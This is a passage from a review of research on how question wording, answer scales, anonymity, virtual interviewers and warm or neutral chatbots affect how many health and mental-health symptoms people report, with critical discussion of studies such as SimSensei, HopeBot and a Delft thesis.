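People can also fail to report real problems when they understand a term more narrowly than the interviewer intends. *Recalling Pain and Other Symptoms* (Fienberg, Loftus and Tanur, 1985) describes a British survey in which only 25% of people said yes to a general question about trouble with their feet. Another 37% reported a problem once the interviewer went through a list of specific conditions. One person explained that their problem was "not trouble, just a corn".

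A foot specialist later examined some of these people and confirmed a problem in almost nine out of ten of those who had reported one, so most of the extra problems reported with the list were probably real. The specialist also found that 21% of the people examined had problems they had not mentioned even with the list. Underreporting remained the larger error, even though naming conditions one by one could easily have led people to overreport.

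The same paper describes the case of James Hannan, who took out a $500,000 life insurance policy in 1978 and died of a heart attack a year later. The insurer refused to pay because he had not mentioned chest pains he had reported to several doctors. When asked whether he had experienced "dizziness, shortness of breath, pain or pressure in the chest" in the past five years, he answered "no". Fienberg and colleagues ask whether he took this to mean pain connected with breathing, and how anyone should answer a four-part question when the answer is mostly no. He may also have forgotten, or lied. The insurer had only his "no" to rely on, much as a doctor may have only a chatbot's summary.

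### Answer options as a hint about what is normal

In the headache study, Loftus also asked how many other headache products people had tried. They reported an average of 3.3 when the interviewer added "1? 2? 3?" to the question, and 5.2 when the interviewer added "1? 5? 10?". The numbers were only examples, and people could give any answer.

The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues worked out why such options matter. Most people do not count their headaches, so they have to estimate. They assume that whoever wrote the options knew how common headaches are, and that the middle options therefore describe an average person and the ends describe unusual ones. They then place themselves relative to that average, so someone who thinks "I get about as many as most people" picks something near the middle, whatever the middle is. Of the four steps of answering a question, this happens mainly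 at the judgment step, and it can happen even if the person is not embarrassed or eager to please.

Schwarz and Scheuring (1992), in *Selbstberichtete Verhaltens- und Symptomhäufigkeiten*, tested the idea on 60 West German adults with psychosomatic disorders. The patients reported how often they had each of 17 physical complaints, using a standard, high-frequency or low-frequency set of answer options. As the theory predicts, the options influenced the reports.

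Knäuper, Schwarz and Park (2004), in *Frequency Reports Across Age Groups*, give more detailed figures from 376 healthy American adults. For headaches and heartburn, the low-frequency options ran from "never" to "about twice a month or more". The high-frequency options ran from "once a month or less" to "daily". Both sets let people say they had a symptom at least twice a month, so the researchers compared how many did with each set.

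| Reported the symptom at least twice a month | Low-frequency options | High-frequency options |
|---|---|---|
| Headaches, ages 20–49 | 37% | 56% |
| Headaches, ages 60 and over | 8% | 12% |
| Heartburn, ages 20–49 | 14% | 33% |
| Heartburn, ages 60 and over | 21% | 28% |

Heartburn looks more common among older people when the question offers the low options, but more common among younger people when it offers the high ones. A researcher who used only one version would have had no reason to doubt the result.

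The options affected older people's reports of symptoms less than younger people's, but affected their reports of eating red meat and buying birthday presents more. Knäuper and colleagues had predicted this. Older people generally have worse memories, which makes them rely more on the options, but they pay closer attention to their health and so need to guess less about symptoms. The pattern supports the theory, although the researchers wanted more direct evidence of what people were thinking. A simpler tendency to avoid extreme options could explain part of the effect. Anyone with two headaches a month had to choose the most extreme option on the low scale, but could choose the second lowest on the high scale.

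Questions about mood have the same problem. During the pandemic, a US government survey asked people how often they had felt nervous or anxious over the past seven days, with the options "not at all", "several days", "more than half the days" and "nearly every day". *The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys* points out that three of the four options describe anxiety on multiple days. By Schwarz's reasoning, people may conclude that feeling anxious that often is common and find it easier to choose one of those three.

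Knäuper and colleagues recommend that researchers let people answer in their own words. The answers will still contain errors, but no scale will push them all in one direction. A chatbot can do this more easily than a paper form, since it can ask "How often?" and accept whatever the person types. But if it adds "for example, once a week or every day?", it reintroduces a scale that can bias the answers, and it may offer different examples to different people.

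### One symptom in four kind wordings

These effects don't depend on the interviewer's manner. Suppose a woman who has two mild headaches a month tells a chatbot that she has been sleeping badly. The chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry, that sounds like a really hard few weeks", and then asks about headaches in one of four ways. The answers are invented, but each follows the direction of the evidence above.

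| The question | What it suggests | What she might answer |
|---|---|---|
| "No headaches on top of it all, I hope?" | The expected answer is no | "No, not really." |
| "Are you getting some headaches as well?" | The expected answer is yes | "Yes, some." |
| "How bad do the headaches get?" | She has headaches, and they get bad | "Fairly bad, sometimes." |
| "Are the headaches a few times a week, most days or every day?" | A few times a week is the low end | "A few times a week, I suppose." |

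She is not really lying in any of these four answers, but each would give her doctor a rather different impression of her condition. Someone who rated the chatbot only on how caring it sounded would probably give all four versions the same score.

Kindness might strengthen some of these wording effects. "I hope" turns a yes into bad news for a listener who has just been sympathetic, and it may feel rude to tell that listener that the headaches don't get bad at all. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied warmth and wording together. The chatbot could also follow its sympathy with "What about headaches?", which is just as kind and does much less to suggest an answer.

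If people report more symptoms to a warm chatbot than to a neutral one, the cause may be its warmth or the questions it asked. An experiment can separate the two only if both versions ask exactly the same questions, but the questions differed in the first Detroit experiment.

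## Virtual interviewers and the belief that no one is listening

Patients may answer a program differently than they would a nurse who asked the same question in the same words, because they may care who hears them. In 2014, researchers at the University of Southern California tested this with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who interviews people aloud about their mental health. Every participant met the same character, but some believed that a computer controlled it and others that a person did.

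SimSensei is much older than today's chatbots and could not compose its own sentences. It used a library of questions and responses its designers had drawn from interviews between people. It began with small talk, such as "Where are you from originally?", moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended by asking what the person was most proud of. The character nodded, asked follow-up questions and sometimes said "I'm sorry to hear that", so it was friendly in much the same way as a modern chatbot.

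### One interviewer, two explanations

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. They told some that artificial intelligence ran the whole conversation. They told the others that the virtual interviewer was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what it said. In both groups, a hidden operator chose the interviewer's lines in some sessions and a program chose them in the rest, so the researchers could separate the effect of believing in a human listener from the effect of having one.

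People who believed a program controlled the interviewer reported less fear of its disapproval than those who believed a human operator did, averaging 16.5 points against 18.6 on a questionnaire. They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to look good to others (56.3 against 59.8). Who was actually in control made no significant difference to either score. The program made more mistakes than the human operators, and people rated it as harder to use, but they didn't report more fear of its disapproval.

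These effects are modest. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.39. At that size, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human was operating the interviewer would be more fearful than the one who believed it was a program about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect on impression management was of similar size and only just statistically significant.

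The researchers also excluded 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed, and everyone who failed a check on who they thought controlled the character. That left 154 people, so about 64 must have failed the check. Removing them makes sense in a study of belief, but it partly undoes the random assignment. For example, anxious people may be more likely to believe that a stranger is watching, and the operator group would then contain more of them.

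Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaires did not measure disclosure itself. One statement about fear concerned the interviewer noticing the participant's shortcomings. Someone who thinks the interviewer is a program might disagree simply because programs don't notice shortcomings, and might still have kept quiet about their drinking. The impression management scale is less direct, because it is based on implausibly flattering claims, such as never regretting a decision. But people completed it after the interview, and it had no questions about what they had told the character.

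Later in 2014, Gale Lucas and her colleagues published a companion article that added measures from the interviews themselves. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, the researchers filmed people's faces, and an observer rated how willing people were to disclose personal information when answering sensitive questions such as "How close are you to your family?" People who believed that no human was watching showed more intense sadness and seemed more willing to disclose. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025) adds that both facial-recognition software and human coders detected this greater openness.

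Facial expressions are harder to control than questionnaire answers, so they are better evidence that people relaxed. But people can look sadder without reporting more symptoms, and nobody compared their answers with an independent record.

The experiment also had no ordinary human interviewer to compare with the machine. Everyone talked to an animated character, and some thought a stranger was watching from another room. One of them complained, "It was weird, like, I don't even know these people." A nurse the patient can see may be much less unsettling, so the study may overstate what people gain by talking to a program instead of a person.

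Gratch and colleagues argue that a live audience can inhibit people even when they know that someone will read their answers later, as users of an AI interviewer usually do. They cite a survey method in which the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, although they know someone will eventually open the envelope.

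### Soldiers who reported more symptoms to a virtual human

Knowing that someone will read the answers later may affect disclosure more when that person is an employer. American service members returning from deployment answer questions about their mental health on an official form, which goes into their military health record. Some worry that they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms.

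Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, tested whether people would report more to a virtual human that interviewed in the same style as SimSensei. In 2013, 29 members of the Colorado National Guard, just back from a year in Afghanistan, answered three questions about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), covering nightmares or unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders, and being constantly on guard. Each person answered on the official form, on an anonymous version of it, and in conversation with the virtual human. The study lost five people to technical failures.

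In 2014 and 2015, the researchers repeated the comparison without the official form. They recruited 132 service members and veterans, of whom 126 completed both parts. The table shows the average number of symptoms people reported, out of three.

| | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Guard members (24) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Service members and veterans (126) | not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
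| Those with milder symptoms (64) | not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Those with more severe symptoms (62) | not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

The National Guard members gave about 6 yeses on the official form, 8 on the anonymous one and 19 to the virtual human, out of a possible 72. The difference between the virtual human and each form was statistically significant. In the larger sample, the difference was much smaller and not quite significant (p = 0.08). It came entirely from people who had scored low on a longer PTSD questionnaire.

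In the National Guard study, the virtual human also asked different questions. The forms asked whether people had ever had an experience "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that in the past month they were "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled". The virtual human asked them to talk about "any times recently when you felt jumpy or easily startled". That wording doesn't require a horrifying experience, and it partly presupposes that they had felt this way. Someone who had jumped when a car backfired could truthfully say no on the form and yes to the virtual human.

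Scoring differed too. On the forms, people decided for themselves whether they had a symptom. In the interviews they spoke freely, and two coders decided whether what they said counted as one. The coders agreed every time, but the speakers might have judged their own answers differently. For example, the coders counted it as avoidance when one person described leaving situations early and added, "I try not to talk to those people." That person might not have considered this a symptom when filling out the form.

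For the second study, the researchers put the virtual human's wording on the anonymous form. The gap between the interview and the form shrank from 0.46 symptoms to 0.16, which suggests that wording explained part of the original difference, although the two samples were quite different. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge two remaining explanations. The form took yes-or-no answers while the virtual human invited longer ones, which may have encouraged people to disclose. Everyone also completed the form before the interview, so they had already had a chance to search their memories when the virtual human asked.

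Lucas and colleagues think rapport made the difference, because the form and the interview were equally anonymous. If anything, the interview was less private, since a camera was recording it. But nobody talked to a version of the character without the friendly manner, so the study can't isolate the effect of rapport. Researchers have since tried to isolate it by comparing warm and neutral chatbots.

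It is also unclear whether the additional reports were true. The 64 people with milder symptoms answered yes about 11 times on the anonymous form and 34 times to the virtual human. Lucas and colleagues suggest that some of them had been hiding symptoms from the questionnaires. They could equally have been fairly healthy people who mentioned ordinary bad dreams because a friendly character asked about them. The way the researchers divided the sample makes this harder to judge. People who report little on one form tend to report little on another, whether they are well or holding back, so any gap between forms and conversation would show up mainly among them. The study did not include a clinical examination, which could have distinguished the two explanations.

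### What anonymity does without a machine

The official form carried a name, so comparing it with the virtual human mixes the effect of the interviewer with the effect of anonymity. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) studied anonymity by itself in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* In early 2009, they handed paper questionnaires to 611 British military personnel in Iraq, alternating between a version that asked for no identifying details and one that asked for a name, service number and address. They promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers.

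Probable PTSD was nearly three times as common among people who answered anonymously (4.8% against 1.7%), but those figures represent only 15 people and 5 people. The rates of common mental disorders were 22.9% in the anonymous group and 18.1% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who answered anonymously were also more likely to agree that they would be seen as weak if they had a mental health problem (47% against 34%).

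Fear and colleagues think the people who gave their names were underreporting, since nobody has an obvious reason to invent symptoms on an anonymous form. That seems plausible, though they note that only interviews or clinical follow-up could confirm it. They also ran several analyses without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the PTSD result is less certain than its significance level suggests.

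Among the National Guard members, removing the name made almost no difference, with 8 yeses against 6. But 24 people are too few to rule out an effect like the British one. The American research also had no group whose conversation with the virtual human went into their military record, so it cannot show whether soldiers would still have disclosed more to the virtual human than on the form if their superiors could have seen both. The situation is roughly similar when an AI interviewer passes a named patient's answers to a doctor.

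### Adding a face to a voice

SimSensei's designers gave it a face to help build rapport, but a face may also make people feel judged. In *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, Lind and colleagues (2013) assigned 235 people to a human interviewer, a recorded voice on a computer, or one of two animated faces, which differed in how much they moved. The same interviewer supplied the voice for all four versions and the facial movements for the animations. Survey organisations already used a voice alone for many sensitive questions.

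*Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2015) lists the topics as alcohol and drug use, sexual behaviour, exercise and religious attendance. Disclosure on these topics means giving the less flattering answer, such as a lower number for exercise. On ten of the questions, people who heard only the voice answered differently from those who met the human interviewer, and generally disclosed more.

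On most of those ten questions, people disclosed less when the voice came with an animated face. They disclosed little or no more to the faces than to the human interviewer, even though a computer asked the questions and they answered by clicking or typing. On some questions, they disclosed less to the face with more movement than to the stiffer one.

Lind and colleagues looked only at questions on which the voice and the human had already produced different answers. This favours the voice, because on some of these questions the voice group would have disclosed unusually much by chance. The human's group would likewise have disclosed unusually little on some of them, which should have favoured the animated faces over the human. The faces still hardly did better than the human, which makes that part of the result more convincing.

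Pickard and Roster (2020) randomly assigned 158 students to answer open-ended questions from a voice alone, an animated interviewer or a human interviewer. Trained judges scored how much each student disclosed. Students disclosed more to the voice than to either interviewer with a face, and about equally to the animated and human interviewers.

These results are compatible with the SimSensei experiment, in which everyone saw a face and only the explanation varied. People may react to an animated face somewhat as they would to a person, even when they know that a program controls it, and more strongly when they think a person does. Gratch and colleagues warned that a virtual human might prompt more impression management than a form does. They also cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients' answers to a virtual human became more flattering over time, while the answers of patients who used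 a text-based system became less so. Increasingly flattering answers would be a problem for a program that checks on the same patient every week.

A text chatbot is as faceless as the recorded voice, but it may lose the voice's advantage if it sympathises and probes.

None of this research on faces could check people's answers against the truth, but Conrad and colleagues could in an experiment about factual questions. They gave 73 people fictional scenarios about housing, work and purchases, so the correct answers were known. People smiled and nodded more at an animated interviewer whose face moved more, but they did not answer more accurately. They were more accurate when the interviewer could explain what a question meant.

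### A program and a psychologist with the same students

A trained clinician may be harder for a program to match than a survey interviewer. In *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews* (Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima, 2018), 55 Japanese students talked to both an animated agent with speech recognition and a clinical psychologist, in random order. They felt far more rapport with the psychologist and told him about more symptoms of past depression and social anxiety.

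By contrast, four students described more severe symptoms of eating disorders to the agent than to the psychologist. One woman told the agent that she binged more than twice a week, but told the psychologist that it happened once in six months. Another told only the agent that her periods had stopped.

The two interviewers differed in other ways that could have affected the results. The agent was female and the psychologist male, which could explain why students found it easier to discuss their bodies with the agent. They also used different diagnostic interviews. The psychologist's took longer and covered the students' whole lives, while the agent's asked mainly about current symptoms, so it is not surprising that he heard more about past depression.

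Yokotani and colleagues generally treated the psychologist's diagnosis as the standard and counted a disorder that only the agent found as a false positive. But for eating disorders, they assumed the more severe account was the honest one. They may well be right, because people often hide these disorders, but they had no medical records to check this against.

Three students had alcohol-related blackouts in the past year, but the agent did not diagnose them with alcohol abuse. Yokotani and colleagues suggest that people may say no to a question about alcohol problems because they don't consider a blackout to be one. If so, making the students less afraid of judgment would not have helped. Asking specifically about blackouts might have helped, as listing specific conditions did in the British survey of foot trouble.

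### What people say they would tell a machine

Most of the apparent advantage of machines disappears when researchers ask people to imagine a consultation. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, surveyed 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each read 12 short descriptions of consultations with a doctor, a doctor assisted by an AI system, or a chatbot alone, and rated how strongly they intended to disclose health information. They said they would disclose most to the doctor and least to the chatbot, in psychiatry as well as in cardiology, orthopaedics and dermatology.

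The survey dates from 2022, when few people had talked to a chatbot built on a large language model. The chatbot it described also replaced the doctor entirely, so people may have been reluctant to confide in it because they did not trust it to diagnose and treat them. That concern doesn't apply to a program that only collects answers for a doctor. Everyone also rated all three arrangements, which made the differences easy to notice and may have exaggerated the preference.

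In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Each person saw the same conversation, held either with a doctor in person, with a doctor through a computer, or with a chatbot called MindGuideBot. People did not feel significantly freer from judgment with the chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in person, 4.23 for the doctor through a computer and 3.85 for the chatbot.

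Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans. Their data support this only for a doctor seen in person, because the difference between the chatbot and the online doctor was not significant. The experiment also didn't separate those two conditions very well, because many people in the online doctor's group apparently doubted that the doctor was human. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they had chatted with a machine, that group averaged 5.12 and the chatbot group averaged 5.92.

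Both studies measured stated willingness, and people may not know what they would do. Someone who says they would rather confide in a doctor could still be too embarrassed to tell one about the voices they hear. Stated willingness does matter before an interview starts, because a patient who distrusts chatbots may refuse to use one. Laboratory experiments can miss these refusals, since their volunteers have already agreed to take part.

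*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues in which 22 adults chatted with two identical, scripted chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected both were chatbots. However, they expressed stronger emotions to D12 and rated it slightly friendlier.

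The sample was tiny, and word count is a crude measure of disclosure, because a long answer about work may reveal less than a short one about drinking. The case for a machine listener depends on people having something they would be ashamed to tell a person, but the topics were fairly neutral, such as social life and personal goals, and gave them little to be ashamed of. People may make more effort on such topics for someone with a name.

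## Warm chatbots that ask about depression and anxiety

SimSensei and the recorded voices could only use prepared lines. A chatbot built on a large language model writes its own replies, so it can respond sympathetically to whatever a person types. A fairly simple experiment should show whether these sympathetic replies change how much depression or anxiety people report. Researchers would randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral version of the same chatbot, have both versions ask the same questions, and compare the symptoms people report.

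There seems to be no published experiment of this kind from 2025 or 2026, though one could have been missed. Some similar studies compare a friendly chatbot with a form, so they can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of having a conversation. Another compares an empathetic chatbot with a neutral one, but it measured how willing people were to answer questions and did not collect their answers. None of these studies found that the chatbot changed people's answers on average, but most were too small to detect a change that could matter to a doctor.

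### HopeBot and the depression questionnaire

The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire about how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood or poor sleep, over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more commonly leads to further assessment. People usually fill in the questionnaire alone, in two or three minutes.

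In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), 132 adults in Britain and China filled in a nine-question depression questionnaire alone and then answered it again, in the same sitting, with a supportive chatbot. HopeBot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, chats for up to 20 turns to build rapport and then asks the nine questions in order. People reply in their own words, and the model assigns each reply to one of the four standard answers. If a reply is vague, such as "maybe sometimes?", HopeBot offers the standard options. The system also looks up passages from therapy transcripts and emotional-support conversations to guide the model's responses.

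The two totals were identical for 59 of the 132 people (45%), and the average gap was 1.26 points. Increases and decreases almost cancelled out, so people seem to have scored only about 0.05 points higher on average with HopeBot. Given the spread of individual differences, the true average shift is probably no more than about 0.4 points in either direction.

Individual results changed more than the average did. Thirty-seven people (28%) fell into a different severity category, such as "mild" instead of "moderate". If each of them moved by one category, the totals imply that 18 moved up and 19 moved down. The number who scored 10 or more hardly changed, from 39 to 37. The two Royal Air Force psychiatrists also had similar totals, though they disagreed a fair amount about individuals.

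The more depressed people were, the lower they also tended to score with HopeBot relative to the form. This trend was slight, about one point between someone who scores 5 and someone who scores 20, and only just statistically significant. If it is real, it is evidence against the worry that a supportive chatbot inflates symptoms, at least among people with the most symptoms.

### What an agreement of 0.92 means

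Guo and colleagues summarise the match between the two sets of scores with an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.92, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The coefficient compares how much people differ from one another with how much each person's two scores differ:

agreement = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between one person's scores)

The study's figures imply that about 92% of the variation in scores comes from some people being more depressed than others (a variance of about 27), and about 8% comes from the form and the chatbot giving the same person different scores (a variance of about 2.3).

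The result therefore depends on who takes part. When participants range from cheerful to severely depressed, their scores vary widely, which makes any disagreement between form and chatbot look small by comparison. In HopeBot's data, for example, agreement was 0.85 among people who scored below 10 on the form and 0.79 among the rest, both lower than the 0.92 for everyone together. The typical gap in points, however, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

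The coefficient is also poor at detecting bias that shifts scores in one direction. The scores below come from an invented example in which eight people complete the PHQ-9 alone, and then with a slightly warm chatbot and a very warm one.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Agreement with form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form alone | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 | |
| Slightly warm chatbot | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 0.99 |
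| Very warm chatbot | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 0.90 |

The slightly warm chatbot raises the scores of six of the eight people by one point, and the agreement coefficient is still 0.99. The very warm chatbot raises everyone's score by three points, so five people reach 10 instead of three. Yet the coefficient is 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. One common version of the coefficient is unaffected by a uniform shift and would be a perfect 1 for the very warm chatbot.

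HopeBot's average score difference of 0.05 is better evidence against a consistent shift in one direction than its 0.92, because the average takes into account whether each difference was positive or negative.

### When people have just answered the same questions

Everyone in the HopeBot study filled in the form before talking to the chatbot. Someone who has ticked "several days" for poor sleep will probably remember that when the chatbot asks about sleep half an hour later, and may want to be consistent. They might have answered differently if HopeBot had asked first. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest varying the order or leaving more time between the form and the chat.

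The study also had no neutral version of HopeBot. HopeBot's supportive tone could have raised some scores while its explanations lowered others, and the average would show neither effect. A third of participants asked it to explain a question or the scoring.

Agreement with the form also can't show that the answers were accurate, because the form is another self-report. Guo and colleagues cite analyses in which a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more identifies between 77% and 88% of people with depression. A chatbot that matched the form perfectly for everyone would miss the same people the form misses.

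Of the 75 participants who compared their two results, 53 (71%) trusted HopeBot's score more than the form's. Some said it gave "examples that clarified my emotions", and others mentioned its emotional support. A smaller number trusted the form more because it was quick and intuitive, and several of them said HopeBot's prompts had made them overthink.

An example can help someone recognise a symptom, but it can also widen what they count as one, and their confidence in the answer doesn't show which has happened. In the testimony experiment by Marquis, Marshall and Oskamp, people questioned supportively thought they had done better, though their recall was no more accurate. People who liked HopeBot may also be overrepresented in its study. The researchers removed 59 of the 191 people who enrolled, mostly because they left much of the final survey blank or gave very thin answers. People who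 found the 25-minute chat tedious were probably more likely to respond that way.

### Comparing a chatbot with a form

In an earlier experiment, *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment* (Schick, Feine and colleagues, 2022), 146 young adults at a laboratory in Karlsruhe answered the same questions on paper, on a web form and with a chatbot, in varying order. The chatbot followed a script, but it had a humanlike icon, made small talk and showed moving dots while it "typed". The researchers expected these features to make people feel watched and so describe themselves more favorably.

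| Average score | Paper | Web form | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, past month | 19.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Distress, past week | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| Alcohol use | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

None of the differences was significant. The researchers also told about half of the participants that someone would review their answers immediately and might follow up. This did not detectably change how answers to the chatbot compared with answers on the forms, even about drinking, which participants rated as the most sensitive topic.

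Memory is a problem here too, because people had only about a minute between one version and the next. Their alcohol scores correlated at 0.99 across the versions, which suggests that many repeated their answers. To avoid this problem, Schick and colleagues also compared only the first version that each person saw. They again found no difference, but this comparison had only about 49 people per version.

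The chatbot wasn't particularly warm, either. Participants gave it 2.7 out of 7 for how much it felt like dealing with a person, compared with 1.5 for the web form and 1.8 for paper. Schick and colleagues mention earlier work in which chatbots with better conversational skills or a more human appearance led people to describe themselves more flatteringly when answering sensitive questions. Their chatbot may have been too mechanical to have that effect, and they called for experiments with chatbots that respond empathically.

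*The Illusion of Empathy* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 149 people either to Elli, a GPT-4 chatbot designed to be empathic, or to an ordinary form with the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, which are questionnaires about depression and anxiety. Nobody used both the chatbot and the form, so nobody could repeat earlier answers. The two groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety scores.

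People trusted Elli less than the form, by about half a standard deviation. (About two thirds of people typically score within one standard deviation of the average.) Some said they were uncomfortable with artificial empathy. HopeBot's users said they trusted the chatbot more, but they had tried both methods and were comparing two results, which differed for most of those who answered.

We can learn little from Elli's result about how warmth affects people's answers, because people did not rate the chatbot as significantly more empathic than the form and so may not have experienced it as warm. Lower trust could also have made some people disclose less while the conversation led others to disclose more. Comparing a chatbot with a form cannot separate these effects, because the two differ in so many ways.

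### An empathetic chatbot and a neutral one

*The Impact of Empathetic Language on Willingness to Disclose* (Sadoukri, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, comes closest to isolating the effect of warmth. It randomly assigned 114 people to an empathetic or a neutral chatbot, 57 to each. Both chatbots followed scripts and asked the same eight questions, on topics such as stress, loneliness, exercise and drug use.

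The neutral chatbot asked each question and acknowledged the response with a phrase like "Your answer has been recorded". The empathetic one began each question with a few kind words. For example, before asking about loneliness, it told people that the feeling was "nothing to be ashamed of".

People rated the empathetic chatbot 3.68 out of 5 for empathy and the neutral one 2.68, a gap of 1.44 standard deviations. But their average willingness to answer was almost the same, at 3.19 with the empathetic chatbot and 3.17 with the neutral one (p = 0.87). The result was similar for questions about feelings and questions about behaviour. What people had said beforehand about sharing mental health information with a chatbot predicted their willingness much better than the type of chatbot did.

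For ethical reasons, participants did not answer the questions. They only rated how willing they would be to answer, as in the surveys about imagined consultations. The experiment therefore tested whether warmth makes people more willing to answer, but not whether a sympathetic remark about stress makes them rate their own stress higher.

The chatbot was also just as kind to people who refused to answer, telling them that this was "completely okay" and that it respected their boundaries. The Detroit interviewers, by contrast, had praised women only when they reported an illness. People have less reason to change an answer if the chatbot is kind whatever they say, and reassurance about refusing could make refusal easier. A chatbot that thanks people for each symptom they mention might have a different effect.

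Older experiments did find that a chatbot's manner affects disclosure. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reviews several. People disclosed more to a mental health chatbot that shared information about itself, and small talk increased both rapport and disclosure. People also disclosed more when a chatbot asked for information piece by piece in conversation rather than all at once.

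These findings are compatible with unchanged questionnaire scores. In an open conversation, a person can write a paragraph about bad nights instead of a sentence, but both may correspond to the same PHQ-9 answer, "several days". Warmth could therefore lengthen people's accounts without changing their scores, and a doctor who reads the conversation might still get a stronger impression of illness than one who sees only the total.

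### How large an effect these studies could have missed

A result of "no significant difference" is only as informative as the study is large. Suppose researchers compare two groups and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The HopeBot figures imply a standard deviation of about 5.4 points for the PHQ-9, which gives a sense of what each effect would mean.

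| Difference in standard deviations | Difference in PHQ-9 points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 174 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,568 |

With 57 people per group, the Delft experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Sadoukri had planned for 200 participants in total but ran out of time. That target was mainly for comparing the two types of question, so even 200 people would have been too few to reliably detect small effects of empathy.

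The Delft thesis's figures imply that empathy could plausibly have changed willingness by up to about 0.3 points in either direction on the five-point scale, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. That makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. The comparison of Elli with a form had about 75 people per group, so it would often have missed a two-point difference on the PHQ-9.

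A one-point difference can matter when a fixed threshold determines who gets further attention. In the HopeBot study, 42 people scored between 5 and 9 on the form. If they were spread evenly over those five scores, about eight of them scored exactly 9. A chatbot that added one point to everyone's total would raise the number of people at or above the threshold of 10 from 39 to about 47, an increase of a fifth, even though nobody had become more depressed.

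The HopeBot study was much more sensitive to an average shift because each person answered twice and was compared with themselves. Its 132 participants were enough to reliably detect a shift of about half a point. But answering twice also lets people repeat their first answers from memory. Using different people in each group would avoid this, but would require hundreds of participants.

Trials of roughly that size are feasible. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomised 981 people in a four-week experiment that compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. They studied how using a chatbot affects people's well-being, not whether the chatbot's manner changes the symptoms people report.

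### Warmth that users do not notice

Anyone who designs such an experiment has to confirm that the warm version really is warmer. A coaching study suggests that asking participants for their impressions is an unreliable way to do this.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a GPT-4o chatbot that encouraged people to exercise. They told the first not to be empathetic and let the second respond in the model's usual manner. The third looked for emotional cues, such as someone saying they could have done better, and responded in ways modelled on how health professionals reply to patients. Thirteen people used the chatbots for six weeks, switching versions each week.

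Some participants rated the non-empathetic version as the most empathetic. The average ratings followed the intended order, at 4.62, 4.79 and 4.96, but the differences were small and not significant. In exit interviews with nine participants, many said they had noticed no difference in empathy. One said they "did not really care" whether an exercise coach was empathetic.

The researchers had another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate 237 of the conversations on three aspects of empathy. The non-empathetic version scored significantly lower on all three. The version with the chatbot's usual manner did not differ significantly from the one modelled on professionals, so it was already about as warm. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be a poor choice as the neutral version in an experiment.

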